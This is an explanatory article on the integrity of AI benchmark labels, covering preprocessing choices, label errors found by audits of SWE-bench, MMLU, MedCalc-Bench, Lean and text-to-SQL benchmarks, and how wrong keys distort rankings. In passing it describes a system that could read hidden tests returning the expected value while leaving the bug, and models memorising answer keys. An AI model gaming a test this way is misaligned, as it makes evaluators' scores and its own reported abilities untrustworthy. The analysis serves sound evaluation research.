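# Integrity of evaluation data: wrong labels, altered labels and the limits of preprocessing in AI benchmarks

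## What is a benchmark label, and what is done to the data before a score is reported?

A benchmark is a fixed collection of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers, and researchers use it to compare AI systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics that represents some task or ability. Each item in the collection pairs a question, an image or a programming job with a reference label, which is the output that the benchmark's makers consider correct. In an exam-style benchmark, the reference labels are the answer key. Papers also call the labels "gold" or "ground truth", although a person wrote them down and may have got them wrong.

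A scorer compares the system's output with the label. It can be a few lines of code, a person or a second language model. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, where output and label must be identical. A metric then turns the marks into a number. The simplest is accuracy, the share of items the system got right:

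$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

Here $f$ is the system, $x_i$ is the question and $y_i$ is the reference label. The bracket equals 1 when the system's answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by a score like this.

Usage varies, and some authors call an item a "sample" or "task instance". In its 2026 guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments, uses "evaluation" to mean what most people call a benchmark. In early 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, was still asking in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* which terms the field should standardise.

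### A multiple-choice question, from exam to percentage

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. One item asks how glucose gets into a muscle cell. The options are through transporter proteins named GLUT4 (A), only when insulin is present (B), via hexokinase (C), or through "monocarbylic acid transporters" (D), a misspelling of "monocarboxylic". The answer key lists A as correct.

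Students gathered MMLU's questions by hand from free online material, including practice questions for the US Medical Licensing Examination. The answer keys presumably came with the questions, so an exam writer decided which answer counts as correct, and a student could have miscopied it. The team divided the 15,908 questions into a development set of five worked examples per subject, a validation set of 1,540 for choosing settings, and a test set of 14,079. After release, only the makers can change the official file, but anyone can download a copy and edit it.

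Preprocessing is any change to the data between release and use. The evaluator (whoever runs the test) puts the question in a prompt, usually after the five worked examples. The wording of the prompt varies between programs. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, published in 2023 by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, compared three public programs for running MMLU. The first opened with a line naming the subject and then gave the bare question. The second kept that line and put "Question:" before the question. The third left out the subject line and used both "Question:" and "Choices:".

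The evaluator also decides what counts as the model's answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the three programs used those probabilities differently:

- The original MMLU code looked only at the letters A, B, C and D and took the most probable. A model whose real first choice was the word "Zygote", in Hugging Face's illustration, still earned the mark if the right letter beat the other three.
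- HELM, from Stanford, took the token that the model would actually produce, so "Zygote" earned nothing.
- The harness from the non-profit EleutherAI, in its January 2023 version, compared whole answers, letter and text together. It added up the logarithms of the token probabilities, with the option of dividing by the number of tokens so that length did not decide the matter.

Although the questions and labels were the same, the model LLaMA-65B scored 0.636 with the original code, 0.637 with HELM and 0.488 with the harness. Falcon-40B scored 0.558, 0.571 and 0.527, so it trailed LLaMA with the first two programs and led with the harness. Newer models seem less sensitive to such details, at least on simple tests. For *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research group Epoch AI varied prompts and sampling settings for one open model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. Average scores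 ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread too small to be statistically significant with so few questions.

When a model answers in free text, an exact match against the label "A" would mark "The answer is (A)." as wrong. Evaluators therefore normalise outputs and labels into a common form before comparing them, typically with a regular expression, a pattern that extracts the letter from the sentence. The evaluator writes this pattern, and correct answers in a format it doesn't cover are marked wrong.

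Whoever publishes the score makes the last choice, which is how to combine the results. Hendrycks and colleagues computed accuracy across all items, while Hugging Face's leaderboard averaged the subject scores, which gives a small subject the same weight as a large one. In Hugging Face's *MMLU reproducibility issue* (2023), a user reported that averaging the subject scores in the results files did not give the displayed figure, and a maintainer replied that the leaderboard applied its own post-processing. Developers who publish their own scores can also choose how to prompt the model. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) lists non-standard prompting by model creators among the things that make MMLU scores hard to compare. Leaderboards exist partly to remove that freedom. According to *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep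 again*, Hugging Face started its leaderboard to put the same questions to every model in the same order.

### A coding task, from bug report to percentage

The second item comes from a bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. On the code-hosting site GitHub, such a report is called an "issue", and a developer can address it with a "pull request", a proposed set of edits that the project's maintainers can merge. The pull request for this issue repaired the function and added a test asserting that `kernS` returns `2*x/(x-1)` for that input.

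In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned thousands of such episodes into a benchmark. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects and kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed test files. Then they ran each project's tests before and after the fix. They kept a candidate only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294. The benchmark grades answers with tests that software developers had written for their own purposes, not with an answer key written by annotators.

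A second group, OpenAI, then changed the collection. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company had 93 developers screen 1,699 of the tasks for vague issue descriptions and for tests that would reject valid solutions. Three developers reviewed each task. OpenAI discarded any task that even one reviewer considered seriously flawed and assembled a set of 500 from the rest. The `kernS` task passed the screening, and no reviewer reported either problem with it.

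The model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. The evaluator chooses the scaffold, the software that prompts the model and gives it tools for reading and editing files. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds alone changes results on the 500-task set by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The evaluator must also keep a working software environment for every task. When OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models, it did not have working environments for all 500 tasks and ran 477.

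The model's answer is a patch, a file that lists which lines to change. The scoring program first tries to apply the patch, and one in the wrong format fails at this step. If the patch applies, the program runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests check that the bug is gone, and the pass-to-pass tests check that the rest of the library still works. The task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, and the published score is the percentage of tasks resolved. A November 2026 survey, *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution*, describes essentially the same rule. The full SWE-bench Verified leaderboard compares whole systems, including the scaffold, and its maintainers added a separate comparison of the language models themselves.

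For scoring, these hidden tests are reference labels. They divide possible patches to `kernS` into right and wrong, just as the letter A divides possible answers to the glucose question. In the formula above, "equals $y_i$" becomes "passes the tests $y_i$". The developer's own fix, often called the gold patch, is not the label, because a different patch that behaves correctly also passes.

A test suite can be wrong, just as a letter can. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem description. A working fix that uses another name fails. The tests also have to stay hidden, because a system that could read the `kernS` assertion could return the expected expression for that one input and leave the bug in place.

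### Four kinds of change

People alter benchmark data for quite different reasons, and the word "cleaning" covers too many of them. The glucose item can illustrate four.

| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Correction | A copy of the test lists C as the key; an editor checks a physiology textbook and restores A. |
| Exclusion | An evaluator doubts the key and leaves the item out of the score. |
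| Transformation that keeps the meaning | An editor fixes the spelling of "monocarbylic", or writes "(A)" for "A." throughout. |
| Tampering | An evaluator changes the key from A to B because the favoured model answered B. |

Correcting a label and tampering with it can look identical in the file, since both replace one letter with another. They differ in the evidence for the new label, and in whether that evidence would be just as good if a different system had benefited from the change.

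Published revisions of MMLU show why the kind of change matters. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) checked a subset by hand, traced questions to their original sources where it could, and recorded the type of each error. It left the existing answer keys unchanged, so this is flagging rather than correction. *MMLU-Pro* (2024), a harder successor, reuses MMLU questions but excludes "trivial and erroneous" ones. Excluding erroneous questions removes items that cannot be scored fairly, while excluding trivial ones, which can be, makes the test harder. OpenAI's 23 missing coding tasks were also exclusions, for reasons unrelated to labels.

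### Training labels and test labels

Machine learning researchers train a system on one set of data, the training set, and measure its performance on another, the test set. Moritz Hardt states the rule in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems: "Anything goes on the training set. Rank models on the test set."

That is why developers may clean training labels however they choose. They may correct them, delete half of them or invent new ones. These choices change the system, $f$, and an untouched test set will show whether they helped. To get more data for training their own model, Jimenez and colleagues dropped the requirement that a pull request contribute tests and collected 19,000 further examples. They had to keep this requirement for the test items, which would otherwise have had no labels.

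Editing the test set changes $x_i$ and $y_i$ instead, so an unchanged system gets a different score. GPT-4o resolved 16% of the original SWE-bench tasks with its best scaffold and 33.2% of the screened 500. OpenAI had good reasons for the screening, and the second figure may well be the better measurement. But the two figures measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show that the model improved. Bean and colleagues therefore ask anyone who modifies an existing dataset to document the changes, justify them and report results on both versions.

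Tuning data falls between the two. An evaluator who tries twenty prompts on the test items and reports the best one has, in effect, trained on those items. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities. Its rule of thumb is to experiment on a handful of items, tune on roughly 70–80% of the rest, and keep a separate 20–30% for the reported result.

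### Leakage and contamination

Even a perfect set of labels measures little if the system has already seen them. This can happen by two routes.

Leakage is information about the test labels that reaches the system or its inputs through data preparation. For example, the worked examples at the top of the prompt might accidentally include the glucose question with "Answer: A" underneath, so the model only has to copy the answer. In a coding benchmark, the equivalent is a solution file that somebody forgot to delete from the test environment.

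Contamination means that test items or their answers were in the model's training data. SWE-bench is exposed to it because its issues, fixes and tests all come from public repositories. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given little more than the task's identifier. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the 500-task set, partly for this reason.

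Some authors use the words more loosely; Eriksson and colleagues treat contamination as a possible instance of leakage. Keeping the two terms separate is useful because the remedies differ. An evaluator who finds a leak can repair the prompt or the environment and rerun the test. A rerun will not remove contamination, which is already in the model, so the evaluator needs new items or, as Hardt suggests, can fine-tune every model on the same task data before comparing them, so that all have had similar preparation.

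### One wrong key in ten

Suppose a multiple-choice test has ten items, no leakage, no contamination and a scorer that works perfectly. Its only fault is that the published key lists C for item 7, when the right answer is B.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | B | D | A | C | A | D | B | C | A | B |
| Published key | B | D | A | C | A | D | C | C | A | B |
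| Model's answer | B | D | A | A | A | D | B | C | A | B |

The model makes one real mistake, on item 4, so its true score is 9/10. On item 7 it correctly answers B, but the scorer compares B with the label, C, and marks it wrong, so the reported score is 8/10.

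## How often are benchmark labels wrong, and why?

Item 7 is a made-up example, but people who check real benchmarks usually find errors like it. Published error rates range from under 1% to well over half. Benchmarks vary in quality, but much of that range comes from which items the auditors chose and what they counted as an error. This section starts with the causes because it is hard to judge a definition of error without knowing how errors arise.

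### Slips, vague categories and inherited labels

Some answer keys are wrong because whoever wrote or copied them made a mistake. One MMLU question asks how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. The keyed answer is that both fall, but GDP doesn't change, because the import raises spending by as much as it lowers net exports. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder found this error after giving 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models. All 12 chose the option with GDP unchanged.

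Labels can also be wrong because they were made for another purpose. RVL-CDIP, the standard test for document classifiers, consists of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. The pages and their labels come from an archive that lawsuits against US tobacco companies made public. According to *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), staff at the library that hosted the archive probably assigned the labels. They were cataloguing legal documents, and a catalogue entry can describe something that the image doesn't show. For example, 494 pages contain the phrase "image not available", and 375 of those are labelled "advertisement", presumably because the catalogue entries were for real advertisements whose scans were missing.

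RVL-CDIP's creators never published definitions of the categories, so some pages had no definite correct label. Scanned cheques, for example, appear under both "budget" and "invoice". Larson and Leach had to choose one, and they chose "budget" because cheques made up 8.8% of the budget pages in their first review but only 3.8% of the invoices. Every cheque labelled "invoice" therefore counts as an error. Errors are most common where two categories overlap. Letters, which are often hard to tell from memos, have an error rate of 31%, compared with 1.5% for résumés.

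Exam questions can be ambiguous too, for example when two options are equivalent or the answer depends on a convention. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found such items in a study of seven benchmarks. They also traced errors from older benchmarks into newer ones. Benchmark makers often reuse questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, or from MMLU-Pro, and copy the wrong answers too. If they then generate several variants of a question with a wrong answer, the variants repeat the error.

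### Labels from language models

Another item in Land and Bikel's study comes from a benchmark that labels one of two answers as better. The question is about business etiquette in Japan. The answer labeled better claims that women are expected to lead business meetings there, while the other covers hierarchy, formal titles and punctuality. Land and Bikel attribute the error to an automatic judge that favors long answers.

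MedCalc-Bench shows what happens when models do most of the labelling. Each of its items gives a patient's notes and asks for a medical score, such as HAS-BLED, which estimates the risk of bleeding. The makers used GPT-3.5 to match notes with scores and GPT-4 to extract the relevant values from the notes. Python scripts then calculated the answer. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, found failures at every step:

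- GPT-4 recorded an impossible value for albumin, perhaps because it had picked up the haemoglobin result.
- A script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, counted one component twice.
- One question asked for a sodium correction that applies to high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low.

To estimate how many labels were wrong, Ye and colleagues first gave Gemini 2.5 Pro each of the 1,047 test labels with a record of how the makers had derived it. They ran the model five times per item and flagged the 279 labels (26.6%) in which at least four runs found a problem. Then they hid the labels and had the same model recompute every score from the notes, with web search and a code tool. They generally accepted a new label if four of five runs agreed, which gave them 887 labels. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5% and another 66 were "not computable".

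Together these make 286 labels, or 27.3% of the test set. Ye and colleagues say "at least" because the 160 items on which the runs disagreed are counted as correct. Among the 887 resolved items, the rate is 32%. The two passes gave similar results, but the same model did both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between different models would be.

As a better check, three physicians divided up 50 items and recomputed the scores without seeing either label. Their scores agreed with 74% of the new labels and 20% of the originals. These items came from those where the old and new labels differed most, so the 80% disagreement with the originals can't be extended to the whole benchmark. The physicians also disagreed with 13 of the 50 new labels, so the 27.3% is best read as the share of original labels that conflict with those of a fairly reliable model.

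Developers also reuse benchmark labels for training, where errors can make the resulting model less accurate. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, one on the original labels and the other on recomputed ones. They used reinforcement learning that rewarded each answer matching the label. On the 50 physician-labelled items, both copies started at 28%. Late in training, the copy trained on original labels averaged 38.4% and the other averaged 51.9%, a gap of 13.5 percentage points. This figure, too, covers only the most disputed items. On the 887 items the gap was 8.7 points, even though the recomputed labels were the answer key there, which favoured the copy trained on them. On three other medical test sets the gap was about one point.

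### Tests that developers wrote for another purpose

SWE-bench and its successors grade fixes with tests that developers wrote for pull requests. A developer writes such a test to confirm that one particular fix works, so the test can rely on details of that fix that nobody else would guess.

OpenAI has audited two benchmarks of this type. The first was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had screened in 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI reported on the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task independently, and a further team checked every problem they raised. They found material faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In about 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation. In about 26 others, the tests checked for features that the task description left out. The remaining 7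 had miscellaneous faults.

The `get_annotation` task is one of the 49. It concerns pyreverse, a tool in the pylint project that draws class diagrams. A user had complained that pyreverse ignored Python's type hints and wanted a parameter with the hint `str` to appear in the diagram as `a : String`. The hidden tests include this line:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
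```

The developer had created `get_annotation` while fixing the bug. Without a function of that name, Python stops at this line with an import error and runs none of the tests in the file, even if the model's diagrams are correct.

The other common fault is tests that check for fixes the task description doesn't mention. In one SymPy task, the original pull request fixed three bugs in the function `nthroot_mod`, and its tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug and then failed the tests for the other two.

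OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a successor with longer tasks, and audited that as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286, which then went through two reviews. In the first, AI agents inspected each project's code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers examined each task, and they judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

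The engineers were especially likely to object to weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. They named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that passed the filter, so both figures leave out any faults in them.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Mathematics benchmarks in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, can still contain label errors if a problem is mistranslated into Lean. The model receives a formal statement and must supply a proof, which a small program called the kernel checks. The kernel cannot check whether the statement is faithful to the original problem. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five of these benchmarks in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*.

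In an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, one item required N to be the smallest period of a pattern. The translator expressed this by assuming that no number below N is a period. But zero is below N, and every pattern repeats after zero steps, so the assumptions contradict each other. Because anything follows from a contradiction, a model can give a valid proof of this theorem without doing any combinatorics.

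An item in another benchmark, ProverBench, has the opposite defect. Its claim is that the integer solutions of $x^2 + y^2 - 1 = 4xy$ satisfy $x + u\sqrt{3} = (2+\sqrt{3})^n$, where $u = y - 2x$. The original problem had $x$ and $u$ swapped. The solution $x = 0$, $y = 1$ makes $x + u\sqrt{3}$ equal to $\sqrt{3}$, which isn't a power of $2+\sqrt{3}$, so the claim is false and every model fails the item.

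Faulty statements can raise or lower a score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements by hand. Two proving models had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Repairing statements that were too weak lowered the pass rates.

They also ran automatic checkers over 13 versions of the five benchmarks, 10,318 problems in total, and got 4,833 findings. The paper warns against interpreting this as a 47% fault rate, since many of the versions are copies of one another and a single statement can set off several checkers. Most findings are only warnings, for instance that a formula contains a division without ruling out zero. Lean defines 2/0 as 0, so the formula still has a meaning, though perhaps not the one the author intended. Only 398 findings come with a computer-checkable certificate that something is wrong,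 and 199 of those are for the same fault, the use of unproved axioms, in one release of ProverBench. However, the checkers can't detect when a translator has left out half the question.

### How to read an error rate

An error rate depends on which tasks it is measured over. OpenAI's 59.4% is a share of the 138 tasks that o3 had trouble with. Models fail either because the task is hard or because the label is wrong, so a set of failures will contain a higher proportion of wrong labels than the full benchmark.

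Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives a formula for this. Let $\pi$ be the error rate in the whole benchmark and $\theta$ the rate in the subset. Let $f$ be the subset's share of the benchmark, and $c$ the share of all the flawed items that ended up in the subset. Then

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = \frac{\theta f}{c} \geq \theta f$$

The inequality holds because $c$ can't be more than 1. For SWE-bench Verified, $\theta f$ is 0.594 × 0.276, or 16.4%, which matches the count of 82 tasks known to be flawed out of 500. The true rate is at least 16.4%, and is exactly that only if none of the other 362 tasks is flawed.

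Such a floor can be far below the true error rate. Guo could measure the gap on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, because other researchers have relabelled all 50,000 of its validation images. Overall, 11.1% of the labels are wrong, but the rate is 61% among the 1,892 images that 66 classifiers all got wrong. Checking only those images would have given a floor of 2.3%, about a fifth of the real figure. OpenAI's subset was a much larger part of its benchmark, so its floor is probably closer to the true rate, though still likely below it.

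In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) checked all 500 tasks. They gave two language models each task's description and tests, asked whether the tests would reject some reasonable fix, and flagged the task if both models answered yes. One flagged task asks for a date widget that doesn't crash when a user enters an enormous year. The tests require it to return the exact string "0-0-0", which the description doesn't mention. They flagged 117 tasks, or 23%, even though they were looking only for tests that are too strict. They flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best systems had solved and 5% of those that nearly all had solved.

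EconoTimes reports wrong answer keys for 63 of 69 MMLU questions, but these 69 were the questions on which all 12 models rejected the key. The 63 wrong keys are 1.2% of the 5,406 questions in the study. Including another 51 wrong keys, which an earlier review had found and at least one model had not rejected, raises the share to 2.1%.

However, a high error rate doesn't always come from a selected subset. FOLIO and MALLS test whether a model can translate English into formal logic. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) describes a human check of all 275 items in FOLIO's validation set, which found annotation errors in about 42.5% of them. The paper reports a rate of 42% for a sample of 100 MALLS items.

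The measured error rate depends on what auditors count as an error. *From Small to Large* (2026) used a language model to check the answer keys of 445 medical exam questions on which leading models disagreed. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, accepted the model's objections to 60 questions (13.5%). Of those 60, 39 were ambiguous, 15 had a second answer that was just as good, 2 had outdated keys, and only 4 (0.9% of the 445) had keys that were plainly wrong.

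RVL-CDIP's 10.5% similarly falls to 3.8% when counting only pages that belong in a different category from the one on the label. The rest of the 10.5% fit no category or more than one.

The error rate for SWE-Bench Pro more than doubles if every repaired or discarded task counts as mislabeled. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%. Of these, 247 had faults in the grading setup or the software environment, such as a script that ran all of a project's tests when only a few were needed. Another 21 were miscellaneous, including some rewording that fixed no defect. Excluding these two groups leaves 212 tasks, or 29%, which is close to OpenAI's estimate.

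| Benchmark | Source | Rate | Sample | What counted as an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | 59.4%; at least 16.4% of the whole | 138 of 500 tasks, chosen because o3 did not solve them consistently | Faulty tests or description |
| SWE-bench Verified | Aggarwal and Hu | 23% | All 500 tasks | Tests that two models judged too strict |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI | 27.4% (agents), 34.1% (engineers) | All 731 tasks filtered, 286 reviewed | Strict or weak tests; incomplete or misleading instructions |
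| SWE-Bench Pro | Dan and colleagues | 66% | All 731 tasks | Any repair specific to the task, or removal |
| MedCalc-Bench | Ye and colleagues | At least 27.3% | All 1,047 test labels | More than 5% from the recomputed score, or not computable |
| Five Lean benchmarks | Ammanamanchi and colleagues | No rate; 398 certified faults | 13 overlapping versions, 10,318 problems | Statement certified as unprovable or empty |
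| RVL-CDIP | Larson and Leach | 10.5% | All 400,000 pages | Wrong category, no fitting category, or several |
| ImageNet | Guo | 11.1%; 61% of the subset | All 50,000 validation images; 1,892 that every classifier missed | Class on the label absent from the image |
| MMLU | EconoTimes | 63 of 69; at least 1.2% of the whole | 69 of 5,406 questions, chosen because 12 models rejected the key | Wrong key |
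| Medical exam questions | *From Small to Large* | 13.5%, or 0.9% | 445 questions on which leading models disagreed | Any upheld objection, or only plainly wrong keys |
| FOLIO | *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* | 42.5% | All 275 validation items | Annotation error |

Auditors make mistakes as well. Aggarwal and Hu tested their two models on tasks whose status was already known, and the pair caught 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. If those figures held across SWE-bench Verified, the true rate $\pi$ would satisfy

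$$0.234 = 0.89\,\pi + 0.04\,(1 - \pi)$$

which gives about 23%, so the misses and the false alarms happen to cancel out. The known tasks were clear cases, though, on which three human annotators had agreed or which later maintainers had repaired, and the models probably do worse on borderline ones.

Human auditors have the same trouble with borderline cases. The 11.1% error rate for ImageNet is based on one of two human relabellings. The other gives a rate of 15.7%, and for 14% of the images the two differ on whether the original label is right.

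## How do wrong labels change scores and rankings?

When the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses a mark, as happened on item 7 of the ten-item test. A model can also gain a mark if its wrong answer matches the key. If these errors affect all models equally, the scores change but the ranking should stay the same. If they affect some models more than others, a worse model can rank above a better one.

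### When the errors are independent of the models

Suppose a multiple-choice test has $K$ options per question, and a share $e$ of its answer keys are wrong. A model has the same true accuracy $a$ on questions with correct keys and questions with wrong keys. When the model makes a mistake, it picks one of the $K-1$ wrong options at random.

The model can earn a mark in two ways. If the key is sound, the model has to be right, which contributes $a(1-e)$. If the key is wrong, the model has to be wrong too, and has to pick the one wrong option that the key lists. The observed accuracy $s$ is the sum:

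$$s = a(1-e) + (1-a)\frac{e}{K-1}$$

A perfect model has $a = 1$ and scores only $1-e$. Collecting the terms in $a$ shows what happens to everyone else:

$$s = \frac{e}{K-1} + a\left(1 - \frac{eK}{K-1}\right)$$

The first term is the same for all models, so it drops out when we compare two of them:

$$s_A - s_B = \left(1 - \frac{eK}{K-1}\right)(a_A - a_B)$$

Wrong keys multiply the gap between the two models' expected scores by the factor in brackets. With four options, that factor stays positive until 75% of the keys are wrong, so the better model still has the higher expected score on any plausible test.

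With $K = 4$ and $e = 5\%$, the factor is $1 - 0.05 \times 4/3$, or about 0.933, and the first term is about 0.017:

| True accuracy | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95.0% |
| 90% | 85.7% |
| 80% | 76.3% |
| 25% (guessing) | 25.0% |

Label errors shrink a true gap of ten points to 9.3 points. They pull every score towards 25%, the score of a model that guesses, so the best models lose the most. In coding benchmarks, a faulty patch will hardly ever pass a test that requires an unguessable function name. Models then gain almost no marks from wrong answers, and the score is about $a(1-e)$, where $a$ is the model's true accuracy and $e$ is the error rate of the benchmark.

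These are expected scores. On a real test, luck can still put the worse model ahead, more easily when the gap has shrunk. A longer test reduces the effect of luck. Benchmark makers often pay several annotators to label each item and take the majority vote. But Dorner and Hardt proved in *Don't Label Twice* that if the aim is to find the better of two classifiers that choose between two answers, it is better to collect one label each for more items.

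The formula gives an idea of why. Say the budget covers 3,000 labels from annotators who are wrong 20% of the time. With two options the shrinking factor is $1-2e$:

- One label on each of 3,000 items leaves 20% of the labels wrong, so the gap shrinks to 0.6 of its true size.
- Three labels on each of 1,000 items leave 10.4% of the majority votes wrong, so the gap shrinks only to 0.79.

But the noise in the measured gap falls with the square root of the number of items, so it is 1.73 times smaller on the longer test. Relative to the noise, the gap is $0.6 \times 1.73 = 1.04$ units on the longer test and 0.79 on the shorter one. The longer test is therefore more likely to identify the better classifier, even though a perfect classifier would score only 80% on it.

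### How a worse model can come out ahead

All of this assumed that a model is as good on the wrongly keyed items as on the rest. Here is a test of 100 items, 10 of them with wrong keys, where that isn't so:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 90 items with sound keys | 80 | 82 |
| Right answers on the 10 items with wrong keys | 10 | 2 |
| True total | 90 | 84 |
| Answers that match a wrong key | 0 | 5 |
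| Score | 80 | 87 |

Model A would score six points higher than Model B if every label were correct, but with the wrong labels it scores seven points lower. Model A gets no credit for its ten right answers on the mislabeled items. Model B loses only two points for right answers on those items and gains five for wrong answers that match the labels.

If the items had four options and the errors were independent of the models, the formula would predict scores of about 81 for A and 76 for B. A's score is close to its prediction, but B's is 11 points above its prediction. B answers 91% of the correctly labelled items correctly, but only 20% of the mislabelled ones. When it gets a mislabelled item wrong, it picks the option marked correct in the key five times out of eight, whereas random mistakes would match the key about one time in three.

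A model might get a profile like B's by training on data with the same mistakes, by memorising the answer key, or by misreading questions in the way the annotators did. Each wrong key can shift the gap between two models by at most two items, which happens when one model answers correctly and the other matches the wrong key. Wrong keys alone therefore can't produce a lead of more than $2e$, or 20 points in this example, though most leaderboards have smaller leads than that.

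### A leaderboard with half its labels in doubt

Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found systems that resemble A and B on a real leaderboard. In a text-to-SQL benchmark, the system receives an English question and a database, and must write a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data. The label is a "gold" query written by a human annotator. The scorer runs both queries and checks whether they return the same result.

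The study covers two such benchmarks, BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow. An AI agent flagged suspicious items, and the researchers checked each flag themselves by running further queries and consulting reference works. They then searched for similar mistakes in the same databases, and for BIRD they added 161 errors from an earlier audit. They judged 263 of 498 items (52.8%) flawed in BIRD's Mini-Dev set, and 76 of the 121 Spider items (62.8%) that have public gold queries. The flaws follow four patterns, and one item can show several:

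| Error pattern | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't do what the question asks | The question wants values strictly between two limits, but the query includes the limits | 77 | 37 |
| The query misreads the database | The question is about schools, but the query lets in school districts | 152 | 44 |
| The annotator got the subject matter wrong | "K-12" becomes grades 1 to 12, without kindergarten | 28 | 9 |
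| The question is ambiguous | It asks for the "doctor's diagnosis", which appears in two tables | 78 | 18 |

To test how the errors affect the ranking, Jin and Zhu drew 100 items at random from BIRD's full development set of 1,534 and repaired the 48 they found faulty. They changed 41 gold queries, as well as 19 questions, 17 notes of background knowledge, the data behind 6 items and one description of a database column.

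One repaired item was a question about which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, so the gold query sorted them alphabetically and would have ranked an 11-minute lap as faster than a 2-minute one. The question was also ambiguous about the year and about whether to return the driver's name or ID. Jin and Zhu rewrote the question to cover all years and request the ID, and changed the query to convert times to numbers. They also added a fictitious 11-minute lap to the database so that an alphabetical sort would return the wrong driver.

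They then ran 16 open-source systems from the BIRD leaderboard on both versions of the 100 items. Twelve scores rose and four fell, with relative changes from −7% to +31%. The average system moved five places, and these moved furthest:

| System | Place on original items | Place on corrected items |
|---|---|---|
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
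| DTS-SQL | (six places higher) | (six places lower) |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |

GSR fell nine places even though its score went up slightly, because the scores around it went up more.

CHESS, whose score rose from 62% to 81%, most resembles model A. It went from wrong to right on 12 items where the researchers corrected only the gold query. On 11 of these, the query CHESS had written for the original test already matched the corrected gold query. In five of the 12, the annotators had left out the keyword DISTINCT when counting, which makes a patient with three lab tests count as three patients.

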